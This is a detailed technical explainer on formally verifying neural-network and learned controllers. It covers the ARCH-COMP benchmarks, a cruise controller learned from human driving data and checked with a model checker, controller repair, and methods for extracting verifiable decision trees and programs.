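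Some of the requirements have also become looser. The "less robust" double pendulum had to keep its angles and angular speeds between −1.0 and 1.7 in 2020, and between −1.7 and 2 in 2026. The aircraft's sideways limit doubled from 0.5 to 1, but the aircraft still exceeds it. These limits are useful for comparing tools, but they lack the independent authority of a traffic rule, so a proof that a network meets them is weak evidence that the network is fit for use.

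The verdict can depend on the timing of the controller's commands, even when the network, starting set and requirement are the same. Most tools model the pendulum's controller as issuing a command every 0.05 seconds and holding it until the next one, and the pendulum then meets its half-second deadline. Immrax models the network as reacting continuously, and the pendulum then misses the deadline from one corner of the starting set. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, trace the disagreements on the single pendulum and on attitude control to this difference.

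The names of the double-pendulum networks are misleading too. The "more robust" one fails within eighteen control periods when all four states start at 1.3, but it has to stay between −1.5 and 1.5. This is a tighter limit than the other network's, so the verdicts don't show which network is better.

A violation also doesn't show that the network copied its expert, an optimal-control program, badly. The aircraft can start with a sideways drift and with roll, pitch and yaw angles of up to 57 degrees, and from the most extreme start it leaves its corridor within 0.7 seconds. The expert might have left the corridor too. The competition checks only the network, so finding out would require running the expert from the same starting state.

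### Why a program is an easier expert than a person

The tools use only the network's weights, so the calculations are no harder when the network imitates a human expert. Imitating a human does affect how easily an engineer can produce a network that passes verification.

When the expert is the formula $-Kx$, an engineer can compute its action at any state, including states the system would rarely visit, and can therefore spread the training data over the whole starting set. If a verifier finds a state where the network fails, the engineer can add the expert's action there to the data and train again. Getting the same data from a human driver might require something dangerous, such as driving ten metres behind a lorry at 30 m/s.

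A formula also always gives the same answer for the same inputs. If two people follow a car with exactly the same gap and speeds, and one brakes at 1 m/s² and the other at 3 m/s², the network that minimises the squared error learns to brake at 2 m/s². That may be harmless when braking, but if half the drivers swerve left around an obstacle and half swerve right, the average steers straight into it. A verifier would find the collision, but more data of the same kind wouldn't remove it.

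Some of the apparent inconsistency in human driving comes from information the network never receives. A driver might brake early after seeing brake lights two cars ahead, but the recording contains only the gap and the two speeds. LQR has no hidden inputs because its action depends only on the state variables in the equations of motion, which are also the variables in the proof. Adding a camera would give the network some of what the driver saw, but would make verification much harder.

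None of this makes a network trained on a program safe, as the aircraft shows, but it does explain why programs are convenient experts for a verification benchmark. Researchers have also run a model checker on a cruise controller learned from human drivers, but that controller is a hybrid automaton rather than a neural network. It has a few driving modes, each with its own equations.

### Training a network so that a proof is possible

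Researchers can train a network in a way that makes it easier to verify. One competition benchmark compares two networks that steer a robot around an obstacle, a standard one trained on individual states and a robust one trained on small sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard network and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one, while JuliaReach could verify only the robust one. Both networks were trained by reinforcement learning, but the set-based method originated in supervised learning, so it should also suit behaviour cloning.

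Training a second network to imitate a controller can make a proof possible. In 2020, the tool ReachNN* couldn't verify the cruise controller for even ten steps because the set it computed became extremely large. It then used distillation to train a second network to imitate the first, with a Lipschitz constant of only 1.2. This constant limits how fast the output can change as the input changes, and a low value keeps the computed sets small. ReachNN* verified the new network in 529 seconds. The proof doesn't cover the original network, so the car has to use the new one.

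A stronger aim is to prove that the system always settles at a target state. A one-dimensional example shows how such a proof works. Suppose a disturbance $x$ grows by 20 per cent at every step unless the controller corrects it:

$$x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + u_k, \qquad u_k = -\tanh(x_k).$$

The tanh function, a common building block of neural networks, is close to a straight line near zero and levels off at 1 and −1. For $x$ between −4 and 4, the ratio $\tanh(x)/x$ lies between about 0.25 and 1. The next value of $x$ is then between 0.2 and 0.95 times the current one, so $x^2$ falls at every step and serves as a Lyapunov function. Beyond about 5, the correction is too weak to stop the disturbance from growing. For example, from $x = 6$, the next value is 6.2.

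A system's region of attraction is the set of starting states from which it settles. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2025) computes an ellipsoid inside this region for systems with many states and deep networks. The method bounds every neuron between two straight lines, as in the example, and combines the bounds into a set of matrix inequalities. If a solver finds a solution, the system settles at the target from every starting state inside the ellipsoid. Narrowing the range over which the bounds hold gives the proof a larger margin but covers fewer starting states. In the example, a range of −2 to 2 keeps the ratio at or above 0.48.

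The method works only if the system's equations are linear apart from an uncertain part with known bounds, and the controller can measure every state. It also lets the controller skip updates when little has changed. Longer gaps between updates reduce communication but can shrink the region that the proof covers. The example is an inverted pendulum.

They assume that the network has already learned, either from recorded data or from a model predictive controller, so their proof comes after the imitation. To build stability into the training, they point to methods such as the one in *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees* by Yin, Seiler, Jin and Arcak (2022). That method splits training into two easier problems, fitting the demonstrations and meeting the stability condition, and alternates between them while drawing their solutions together. If the expert's behaviour doesn't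 meet the condition, the network has to depart from it.

Stability also needs a target state. A car following another has one, a constant gap at equal speeds, but an overtaking car has no single state to settle into.

### Steering from camera images

Requirements are harder to write down when the network's input is an image. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024), Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues describe their attempt to verify such a network for a small robot on a track made of Lego road plates. They placed the robot at various points, took 385 pictures and labelled each with the coordinates of the centre of the path. A network with 234,136 parameters learned to predict those coordinates rather than to imitate a human driver, and a separate calculation turned the coordinates into motor commands.

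The requirement that the robot stay on the track concerns its position, but the network receives 12,544 grey pixels. To verify the requirement directly, the researchers would have to specify every image that the camera could produce at each position, under any lighting. They checked local robustness instead:

$$\|x - x_0\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \|N(x) - N(x_0)\|_\infty \leq \delta.$$

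This means that if no pixel differs by more than $\varepsilon$ from its value in a given picture $x_0$, neither predicted coordinate moves by more than $\delta$. This property is a poor substitute for the original requirement because turning the robot slightly can change many pixels by far more than $\varepsilon$, even though the road barely moves in the picture.

The group trained one network normally and another with an extra penalty for violating this limited robustness property. The penalty greatly improved the results on test images, but none of the tools proved the property for either network. Some didn't support the network's operations, and one returned "unknown". NNV did compute bounds for one image, which was 112 pixels wide. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it placed the horizontal coordinate between 9 and 107 for the normal network and between 8 and 107 for the other. If brightness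 runs from 0 to 1, that $\varepsilon$ is about a quarter of one step on the usual 256-step scale. Bukhari and colleagues interpret the wide bounds as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes, but they could equally come from the tool's over-approximation.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, keep the requirement in terms of the road and, as in the benchmark with the taxiing aircraft, use a second network to generate the images. Its inputs are the vehicle's position and a list of random numbers that represent factors such as lighting and perspective. The verifier then follows the vehicle from one starting state, accounting for every image the generator could produce and every image within a margin $\varepsilon$ of those. The proof carries over to the real camera if every real image lies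 within $\varepsilon$ of some generated one. The researchers note that this condition requires enough training data and a sufficiently rich generator. As in the taxiing benchmark, the verifier can't check whether the condition holds.

Covering all starting states in this way would take too much computation, so they draw $N$ of them at random and count the number $V$ for which the verifier succeeds. With confidence $1 - \delta$, the probability that a new start from the same distribution is safe for the chosen number of steps is at least

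$$\frac{V}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

If all 1,000 starts pass, at least 95.7 per cent of starting states are safe, with 95 per cent confidence. Raising that bound to 99.9 per cent with the same formula would take about 1.8 million starts, all of which would have to pass. The result combines a proof over the generated images with a statistical guarantee over starting states.

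Imitation is a secondary part of the training. Training starts with an "anchor" controller that already performs well in tests, for example one trained by reinforcement learning. The new network is penalized for departing from the anchor's actions and for letting the range of reachable positions spread too quickly. The group tested the method on simulated aircraft landings, simulated lane following and a small F1Tenth race car on a physical track, and reported considerably stronger safety than existing methods.

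### Repairing a controller that fails

When a proof fails, the controller may need changing. Blocking the last action before a crash doesn't help if a car was already going too fast to stop, and retraining can introduce new failures elsewhere. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) presents ReachECO, which instead changes the controller only in selected situations.

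The program works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each. It computes the reachable set step by step until part of it is unsafe, then looks for a safe alternative action. If there is none, it goes back one step and searches for a sequence of safe actions from there, going back further if necessary. Because each cell can have only one action, the program must also find a combination of changes that fixes all the failures at once. Any repaired controller it returns comes with a proof, but it can also return "unknown".

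The researchers repaired five cruise controllers that follow a car travelling at constant speed. Given only that a collision is unsafe and that full braking is available, ReachECO took about 19 seconds per controller, changed 13 per cent of the cells on average and proved safety over an unlimited time horizon. When it was also given the states from which a collision is unavoidable, it took 2 seconds and changed 8 per cent. Retraining the same kind of controller on its failures took 25 seconds and changed 97 per cent.

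In another test, a simulated car had no failures in 1,000 trial runs, but the reachability analysis found a possible violation after three steps. Changing 39 cells was enough for a proof. The repair did not establish whether those cells had contained real but rare failures or the over-approximation had raised a false alarm.

All these controllers learned by reinforcement learning, but the method could also repair a cloned policy with the same cell structure. The repaired policy would imitate its expert less closely, because each changed cell replaces an action learned from the expert. The difference would be small if the policy fails only in a few emergencies. But if the recorded drivers habitually follow at 25 metres and the specification requires 48, the repair would have to change how the car behaves in ordinary traffic.

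## What did a model checker find in a cruise controller learned from human drivers?

In *Learning a Safety Verifiable Adaptive Cruise Controller from Human Driving Data* (2019), Lin, Verwer and Dolan took an adaptive cruise controller learned from recordings of motorway traffic and tested it with a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach and looks for forbidden ones. The learned controller failed, but it passed after the researchers added a rule that brakes hard whenever the gap gets too short. They published the work as *Safety Verification of a Data-driven Adaptive Cruise Controller* (2020). The controller isn't a neural network and the study is several years old, but few later results bear so directly on whether a policy copied from people can meet a safety requirement.

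### From recordings to driving modes

The controller is a hybrid automaton, which switches between driving modes that each have their own equation. *MOHA* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes how to learn one from NGSIM, a public dataset that tracks individual vehicles on two American motorways ten times a second. Each recording covers one car following another and gives the gap between them, the follower's speed and the relative speed, which is negative when the follower is closing in.

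The first step turns these numbers into events. A clustering algorithm called k-means groups similar moments and represents each group by its average, or centroid. For one 15-minute period on the I-80 motorway, it produced ten groups, labelled a to j. *Intelligent control systems*, Lin's doctoral thesis (2019), lists them all. In event c, the typical follower is 15.6 metres behind the leader, driving at 7.7 m/s and closing at 2.9 m/s. In event d, the gap is almost the same, but the leader is pulling away at 4.8 m/s. A recording then becomes a short list of events, each with the time since the previous one. The times matter because gentle and harsh braking can produce the same events at different rates.

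An algorithm called RTI+ learns from these lists a timed automaton, which is a diagram of states joined by arrows, each labelled with an event and a range of times. RTI+ starts with a large tree that contains every recorded sequence. It merges two states if the behaviour that follows them is statistically similar, and splits an arrow in two if early and late occurrences of its event lead to different behaviour. The automaton learned from the I-80 data has 34 states. At one of them, it takes one arrow if a follower that has dropped back starts catching up within 3.7 seconds, and another if the follower starts later.

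The program then sorts the states into modes. It finds short runs of states that recur in many recordings, groups similar runs, and assigns each state to the group in which it appears most often. One mode contains a loop through events d, j, c and j again, in which the follower stays close while its speed drifts slightly above and below the leader's. Other modes represent steady following at medium and long distances.

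Finally, each mode gets its own car-following law. The verified controller uses a linear law that Walter Helly proposed in 1959,

$$a = C_1\,(w - v) + C_2\,(g - D), \qquad D = \alpha + \beta v,$$

where $g$ is the gap, $v$ the follower's speed, $w$ the leader's speed and $D$ the gap the driver wants. Closing in on the leader lowers the acceleration, and so does a gap shorter than $D$. A gap longer than $D$ raises it, so a car that is closing in from far away may not slow down at all. A search algorithm picks the four constants that best reproduce the recorded driving in that mode. The researchers also built a version with a single mode, which uses the same four constants everywhere.

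The *MOHA* paper already warned that such a controller has no safety guarantee and might have learned from poorly skilled drivers. It proposed model checking as a remedy.

### Translating the controller

The model checker, SpaceEx, accepts only linear equations and linear conditions. Helly's law is linear, although Lin and colleagues had to leave out the driver's reaction time because SpaceEx can't keep track of past values. The events look harder to express, because finding the nearest centroid means comparing squared distances. But the squares cancel. If $x$ is the current measurement and $m_c$ and $m_d$ are the centroids of events c and d, then

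$$\|x - m_c\|^2 \leq \|x - m_d\|^2 \;\Longleftrightarrow\; 2\,(m_d - m_c)\cdot x \,\leq\, \|m_d\|^2 - \|m_c\|^2.$$

With the centroids from the thesis, a moment is closer to c than to d when

$$7.70\,(w - v) - 0.08\,g - 1.80\,v \leq -6.09.$$

Comparing c with every other centroid in this way gives a set of linear conditions that define a flat-sided region called a Voronoi cell. The ten cells fill the space of measurements and have exactly the same boundaries as the original rule, so this part of the translation adds no error.

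The automaton also had gaps. In a state where the recorded drivers only ever went on to event c or d, it had no instruction for the other eight events, but a model checker tries every event that is physically possible. The researchers added arrows for the missing events in neighbouring cells, since a car can't jump over a cell. All of these arrows lead to the initial state, which encodes no assumptions about what happened before. This is a sensible default, but it doesn't come from the recorded driving.

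A program called MO2SX carries out the translation and writes a SpaceEx model of about 1,500 lines.

### What passed and what failed

In the highway test, the leader starts 150 metres ahead, the maximum range of the follower's radar. Each car can start at any speed between 22 and 33 m/s, or about 80 to 120 km/h. The leader can slow down at any time at up to 4 m/s², but never below 22 m/s. Its maximum acceleration is set to zero, so it never speeds up. The follower can also brake at up to 4 m/s², and it can stop completely. An urban test uses the same starting gap, with the leader travelling at between 3 and 22 m/s.

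The purely learned controller failed both tests. The researchers then tried two braking rules, each of which overrides the controller and brakes at 4 m/s². The headway rule applies when the gap is shorter than the distance the follower would cover in a set time, with two seconds as the suggested value for motorways. The braking-distance rule applies when the gap is shorter than

$$\frac{v \cdot v_{\max}}{2 \cdot 4},$$

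which replaces the true braking distance $v^2/(2 \cdot 4)$ because SpaceEx can't handle the square. On the highway, where $v_{\max}$ is 33 m/s, the two formulas agree at top speed. At 22 m/s the replacement asks for 91 metres when 61 would do.

Every controller passed both tests with either rule. Lin and colleagues recommend the headway rule because they expect the braking-distance rule to cause traffic jams by keeping cars too far apart.

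They also measured how closely each controller resembled human drivers by replaying the leader's movements from test recordings, letting the controller drive the follower, and comparing the result with what the human follower had done. They compared these controllers with a small neural network trained on the same task and a conventional PD controller, which reacts to the error in the gap and to how fast that error is changing. The table gives the results without and with the headway-based safety state. Jerk measures how abruptly the acceleration changes, and the human drivers' value was 0.0574 m/s³.

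| Controller | Whole-trajectory error, without → with rule | One-step error, without → with rule | Whole-trajectory jerk, without → with rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, several modes | 0.1083 → 0.1037 | 0.0316 → 0.0329 | 0.0037 → 0.0373 |
| Learned, one mode | 0.1124 → 0.1089 | 0.0317 → 0.0329 | 0.0029 → 0.0323 |
| Conventional (PD) | 0.1387 → 0.1391 | 0.0543 → 0.0488 | 0.0438 → 0.0380 |
| Neural network | 0.3451 → 0.2411 | 0.0408 → 0.0423 | 0.0047 → 0.0359 |

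The learned automaton followed the human trajectories most closely, both with and without the rule. Most of this accuracy came from Helly's law, since the version with a single mode did almost as well as the one with several. The neural network predicted the next moment better than the PD controller but did much worse over whole trajectories, where each error affects the next input. The PD controller came closest to the human value for jerk, both with and without the rule, while the automaton without the rule drove far more smoothly than people do.

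### Why the learned controller crashes

Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to the recordings, which contain no collisions or near-collisions and therefore no emergency braking to copy. They support this with the constants of the single-mode law, $C_1 = 0.0425$, $C_2 = 0.0051$, $\alpha = 22.37$ and $\beta = 0.1$. In the worst case, the follower is doing 33 m/s and has no gap left to a stationary leader. According to the paper, the law then brakes at 1.68 m/s². The printed constants actually give

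$$0.0425 \times 33 + 0.0051 \times (22.37 + 0.1 \times 33) \approx 1.53 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

Setting $\beta = 1$ gives 1.68, so the 0.1 may be a misprint. The difference hardly matters, because even braking at a constant 1.68 m/s², a car needs 324 metres to stop from 33 m/s, compared with 136 metres at 4 m/s².

The law still crashes in the highway test, even though no leader stops there. Lin and colleagues don't work through an example, but their constants are enough to calculate one. Suppose the leader holds a steady 22 m/s and the follower approaches from 150 metres at 33 m/s. The closing speed of 11 m/s contributes −0.47 m/s² to the acceleration. But the law's target gap is only 26 metres, so the extra 124 metres contribute +0.63 m/s², and the follower would speed up if it weren't already at its limit. It starts to slow down at a gap of about 117 metres, never brakes harder than about 0.5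 m/s², and hits the leader after some 15 seconds, still closing at nearly 8 m/s. With $\beta = 1$ it crashes a second or two later. Both crashes are real, so the single-mode law's failed check was not a false alarm caused by SpaceEx's over-approximation.

Missing emergencies are only part of the explanation, because steady braking at just over 0.4 m/s² from the start would have prevented this collision, and any driver routinely brakes that hard. The controller probably also failed because the recordings come from much slower traffic. They cover I-80 from 4:00 to 4:15 p.m., as congestion was building up, and the centroids have speeds between 4 and 19 m/s. A car doing 33 m/s and closing at 11 m/s on a leader 40 metres ahead is classified as event g, in which the typical driver is doing 13 m/s. The researchers added the urban test to see how the controller coped with unfamiliar traffic, but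 the urban speeds are closer to the training data than the highway speeds are. *FollowNet* (2023), a benchmark of car-following models, similarly warns that models trained on NGSIM may do worse on other datasets.

Faster recordings might fix the gentle approach, but a law fitted to them still wouldn't make an emergency stop. For the car to brake at 4 m/s² in the worst case above, $C_1$ would have to be about 0.117, nearly three times its fitted value. The car would then react nearly three times as strongly to every small difference in speed, which is not how people drive in ordinary traffic. A separate emergency mode could have its own constants, but fitting them would require recordings of enough emergencies.

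### The braking rule carries the proof

The safety tests include a "random follower", a controller that may choose any acceleration within the car's limits at any moment. The results table in Lin's thesis shows that it passes both tests once the headway rule is in place, so by this standard it is as safe as the controller learned from human drivers.

Lin and colleagues call the random follower "an over-approximation over any controller", meaning that its possible behaviours include those of every other controller with the same limits. The proof for the random follower therefore covers all the others. They conclude that their automaton is safer than neural networks, but the safety results don't support this. They compared the neural network for human-likeness but left it out of the safety tests, which it would also pass if it had the same braking rule.

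A short calculation shows why the learned part makes no difference on the highway. The leader never goes slower than 22 m/s, so the gap can shrink only while the follower is faster than that. If the follower is doing 33 m/s when the rule takes over, it has to lose 11 m/s, and at 4 m/s² the gap shrinks in the meantime by at most

$$\frac{(33 - 22)^2}{2 \times 4} \approx 15 \text{ metres}.$$

The two-second rule takes over at a gap of 66 metres. At lower speeds it takes over at a shorter gap, but never below 44 metres while the follower is still faster than 22 m/s, and the car then needs less than 15 metres to avoid a collision. So the cars can't collide over any length of time, whatever the controller does before the rule applies. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses the same formula for the distance needed, and proves a cruise controller safe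 as long as the gap is at least the square of the relative speed divided by twice the braking limit.

Some engineers separate the two parts on purpose. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) divides an automated car's decisions between a nominal controller, which may be complicated, and a simpler safety controller that checks the nominal controller's output. Only the safety controller then needs a proof. In the cruise controller, imitation makes the car drive more like a person in ordinary traffic, and the rule keeps it from crashing.

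### A stationary car in the lane

The proof depends heavily on the assumption that the leader never drops below 22 m/s. Lin and colleagues don't calculate what happens without it, but this can be worked out from the same formula. A car doing 33 m/s needs 136 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle, but the two-second rule starts braking at 66 metres, so the car hits the obstacle at about 24 m/s (85 km/h). A car doing 33 m/s avoids a collision under this rule only if the leader is travelling at a steady 10 m/s or more.

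The distance covered in two seconds is proportional to speed, whereas braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car braking at 4 m/s² can therefore stop before a stationary obstacle two seconds ahead only if its initial speed is at most 16 m/s, or 58 km/h. Jin (2025), in *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors*, finds the same problem in standard traffic models. A following car that keeps a gap of 1.6 seconds and approaches a stationary car at 30 m/s would have to brake at about 9.4 m/s². Jin puts comfortable braking at 1.67 m/s² and emergency braking on a dry road at about 9 m/s².

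The braking-distance rule would handle a stationary car, because at 33 m/s it takes over at 136 metres. But that is barely within the radar's range. If the radar first detects the car at 150 metres, the rule takes over 14 metres later, after about 0.4 seconds. Lin and colleagues advise against using this rule.

In the urban test, the follower may be travelling at 22 m/s and the leader at 3 m/s, so the follower needs 45 metres to brake safely. A two-second rule would start braking at 44 metres, and the cars would collide at about 3 m/s. The paper doesn't give the headway for this test, but the rule passed, so the headway was presumably a little longer than two seconds.

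The proof also assumes that the cars start 150 metres apart, so it doesn't cover a car that cuts in 10 metres ahead at 22 m/s, when a follower at 33 m/s would need 15 metres to avoid hitting it. It also doesn't cover a leader that makes an emergency stop at Jin's 9 m/s². From 33 m/s, that leader would stop in about 61 metres. A follower 66 metres behind at the same speed, braking at 4 m/s² from the same instant, would hit it at about 9 m/s. In the model, the follower also has perfect measurements and brakes that respond immediately.

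### Putting the braking in automatically

The model checker found that the controller was unsafe, but people chose how to fix it, and Lin acknowledges in his thesis that the process was not fully automated. He proposes feeding the model checker's counterexamples back into learning until the controller passes. The *Publications* list on his website, which runs to 2026, includes no direct sequel. The later driving papers listed there are mostly about keeping a car safe during operation, for instance by using control barrier functions to restrict the controller's actions.

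ReachECO, the repair program by Kresse and colleagues, comes close to the loop Lin had in mind. When it could substitute only full braking, it had the same remedy as Lin and colleagues, but nobody specified when it should brake. Most of its changes were still close to the boundary beyond which a collision is unavoidable. The controllers' average reward, which also counts comfort, rose from 2,434 to 3,861 after the repairs.

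That experiment is easier than the highway test because the lead vehicle drives at a constant speed. A policy cloned from human drivers also has no reward for measuring whether a repair has made it worse. The repaired policy could only be compared with the recorded driving, which may not include emergencies.

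## Can readable rules be extracted and verified instead?

The cruise controller learned from human drivers failed its safety test, but a model checker could test it because it consisted of a few driving modes with linear equations. To make other learned policies checkable, an engineer can either train a network and then extract simple rules that copy it, or learn simple rules directly from the demonstrations. The rules are usually a decision tree, a short program or a formula with a few constants.

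### From a tree to linear constraints

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action. For the following car, let $c = v - w$ be the closing speed. A tree with two splits might brake at 4 m/s² if the gap is at most 40 metres, otherwise brake at 2 m/s² if the closing speed is above 5 m/s, and otherwise hold its speed. Each of these three endings is a leaf, and the whole policy fits in one formula, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or":

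$$(g \leq 40 \wedge a = -4) \;\vee\; (g > 40 \wedge c > 5 \wedge a = -2) \;\vee\; (g > 40 \wedge c \leq 5 \wedge a = 0).$$

Suppose the car must brake whenever the gap $g$ is below 50 metres and the closing speed $c$ is above 3 m/s. Only the last leaf gives no braking, and it applies when $g > 40$ and $c \leq 5$, so a violation must satisfy those two conditions as well as $g < 50$ and $c > 3$. A gap of 45 metres and a closing speed of 4 m/s satisfy all four, so the tree breaks the requirement. If an engineer lowers the closing-speed threshold from 5 to 3, a violation would need both $c \leq 3$ and $c > 3$. No number satisfies both, which proves that the revised tree meets the requirement.

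Closing the loop adds the equations of motion. If the leader holds a steady speed, the situation a tenth of a second later is

$$c' = c + 0.1\,a, \qquad g' = g - 0.1\,c - 0.005\,a.$$

The acceleration is constant within each leaf, so everything stays linear. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether any values satisfy a mix of logical and arithmetic conditions. It can chain ten steps and search for a crash. With three leaves, ten steps allow $3^{10}$, or 59,049, sequences of leaves, but most are physically impossible and the solver can discard them early.

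Reachability analysis becomes simpler too. *VESPA* (2026), a verification method for tree policies, represents the possible states as a box. Each leaf also covers a box, and the overlap of two boxes is another box, so the tool can split the set into boxes that each have a single action. Unlike bounding a network's outputs, this splitting adds no error, although applying the equations of motion can still add some at each step.

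### How VIPER builds a tree from a network

The best-known extraction method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed to copy networks trained by reinforcement learning. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits. In the first round this is the network itself, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
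2. Look up the network's action in each of those states, and add the results to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Weight each state by how costly a mistake there could be, and draw a new training set in proportion to the weights.
4. Fit a new tree to that set with CART, a standard algorithm that adds one split at a time.

After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps the best tree. The first two steps come from DAgger, an earlier imitation method, and supply the right actions for states the tree reaches only through its own errors.

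VIPER's own addition is the weight,

$$\ell(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the total future reward if the network controls the system from state $s$ onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total if the system first takes action $a$ and the network then takes over. On an open road, the network's action might lead to a total of 100 and the worst action to 99, which gives a weight of 1. Ten metres behind a braking lorry, the totals might be 95 and 0, which gives a weight of 95. Training with these weights concentrates the tree's limited splits where a wrong action does the most damage. For a perfect score at the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (splits and leaves together), while DAgger without the weights needed 7,967.

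### What Bastani and colleagues proved

| System | Tree size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Pong | 31 nodes | After a repair, never loses, with no time limit |
| Pole on a moving cart | 3 nodes | Pole stays up for ten steps, in linearised equations |
| Pole on a cart, balancing in place | 3 nodes, with a linear formula in each leaf | Settles from a small region around the target, in approximate equations |
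| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | Distance to the nearest change of action, at five sampled states |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 nodes | No proof |

In the simplified Pong, a ball bounces around a box with a paddle at the bottom. The proof shows that a ball starting in the top half always returns there within 40 steps, provided it moves vertically by more than one unit per step. The same argument applies from the new position, so the game never ends.

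The first version of the tree failed this check, although it had a perfect score over 50 test games. The solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. The researchers examined this counterexample, found a region where the tree's action was clearly wrong, and added one split to correct it. Making the paddle one unit longer also worked. Each check took about five seconds.

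The cart proofs are weaker. The first covers only ten steps of a test run that lasts 200. For the second, neither the original network nor its tree settled at the target, so the researchers switched to an expert based on iLQR, the optimal-control method behind several of the competition's networks. The second proof concerns only the leaf that contains the target, where the policy is a single linear formula. It uses the overlap between that leaf and the formula's region of attraction, but a trajectory that starts in the overlap could leave the leaf before it settles. A strict proof needs a region inside the leaf that no trajectory leaves.

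For Atari Pong, the researchers had no equations of motion, so they couldn't prove anything about winning. They computed how far each of five states could shift before the tree's action changed, which took under three seconds per state. Reluplex, an early network verifier, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. But it was analysing a separate network that took seven numbers as input, not the image-based network that the tree had copied. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) adds that verifiers for trees and for networks are such different software that their running times reveal little about the models themselves.

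### What a human expert would have to supply

VIPER needs the expert's action in any state the tree reaches, and a value for every action the expert could have taken there. The actions are easy to get from a program, but a person would have to respond to thousands of situations in a simulator and might act differently on the road. The values are even harder to get, because a recording shows that a driver braked at 2 m/s², but not how much worse the outcome would have been at 1 or 3 m/s².

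Some networks lack these values too, including those trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For these networks, VIPER instead uses the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action. An engineer could do something similar for human drivers by training a network to predict how likely each action is and then running VIPER on that network. The weights would measure how unusual an action is rather than how harmful it is. Hardly anyone brakes hard on an empty road, so states there would get high weights, even though braking hard there usually does little harm.

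*Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) removes one of the two requirements by working from a fixed set of the network's own runs, much like a set of recordings. Li, Yu and colleagues argue that the extra states VIPER collects can distort the tree, because the network might never encounter some of them. But their method still chooses each split using the network's estimate of how much better or worse every action is than its usual behaviour, which human recordings don't contain.

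### Programs learned directly from people

The cruise-control automaton shows that rules can come directly from human recordings. *Programmatic Imitation Learning from Unlabeled and Noisy Demonstrations* (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) presents a more general method, PLUNDER, which produces short programs. It is designed for recordings that contain speeds and accelerations but not the driver's intended manoeuvre. PLUNDER alternates between using the current program to estimate which manoeuvre was under way at each moment and searching for a small change to the program that fits those estimates better, while penalising longer programs.

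Most of the demonstrations came from programs that the researchers wrote by hand, with added noise, but people also demonstrated two simulated driving tasks with joysticks. The programs learned from the joystick demonstrations were about twice as large, with 196 elements instead of 96 for passing traffic and 98 instead of 46 for merging. On average, PLUNDER's programs completed their tasks in 90 per cent of trials. Xin and colleagues describe the learned rules as amenable to formal verification, but they didn't verify any.

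The rules' conditions are probabilistic, which complicates a proof. One learned rule moves the car into the left lane when the car ahead is close and certain other conditions hold. With the rule's printed constants, the closeness condition holds with a probability of about 97 per cent at a gap of 28.6 metres, one half at 30.6 metres, and roughly one in 18 million at 40 metres. The probability never reaches zero, so a proof can't rely on the condition staying false. A probabilistic model checker could instead bound the chance of a bad lane change. Replacing each condition with a sharp threshold would allow an ordinary proof, but it would apply to the modified program rather than the learned one.

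Other program-learning methods differ in what the expert has to provide and in what the program may contain. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) describes an earlier search for driving programs in the TORCS racing simulator that relies on DAgger, which needs an expert that can label new states. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) points out that such methods search within a small language designed for the task, which limits what the programs can express. *InterPReT* (2026) drops this restriction. It generates a program's structure from a layperson's instructions and fits the numbers to that person's demonstrations. The program can be any differentiable function, including a neural network, so a policy written as code isn't necessarily easier to verify.

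### A loop of learner, demonstrator and verifier

VIPER checks the tree only after training. *Formal Policy Learning from Demonstrations for Reachability Properties* (Ravanbakhsh, Sankaranarayanan and Seshia, 2019) puts the check inside the training loop. The policy is a weighted sum of functions that an engineer picks in advance, such as $a = \theta_1 g + \theta_2 c + \theta_3$ in the car-following example. A learner proposes the weights, and a verifier looks for a run that never reaches the goal. If it finds one, the program picks a state on that run where the policy's action conflicts with the demonstrator's advice, adds the advice for that state to the training data and starts another round.

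The demonstrator gives a range of acceptable actions for each state. It has a cost function that falls as the system approaches its goal, and it accepts any action that lowers the cost at least a set fraction as fast as its own choice would. If it accepts anything from −4 to −1.5 m/s² at a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 5 m/s, the weights must satisfy

$$-4 \;\leq\; 30\,\theta_1 + 5\,\theta_2 + \theta_3 \;\leq\; -1.5.$$

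Every answer adds linear constraints like these. A simple policy is more likely to fit a set of ranges than a set of exact actions.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues proved that, if the verifier is sound, any policy the loop accepts reaches the goal from every starting state. They also proved that the loop always ends, either with a policy or with a report of failure. Each counterexample rules out a sizeable part of the remaining combinations of weight values, and the loop reports failure when hardly any are left. The maximum number of rounds in the paper's formula grows roughly with the square of the number of weights, although the paper describes it as proportional to that number.

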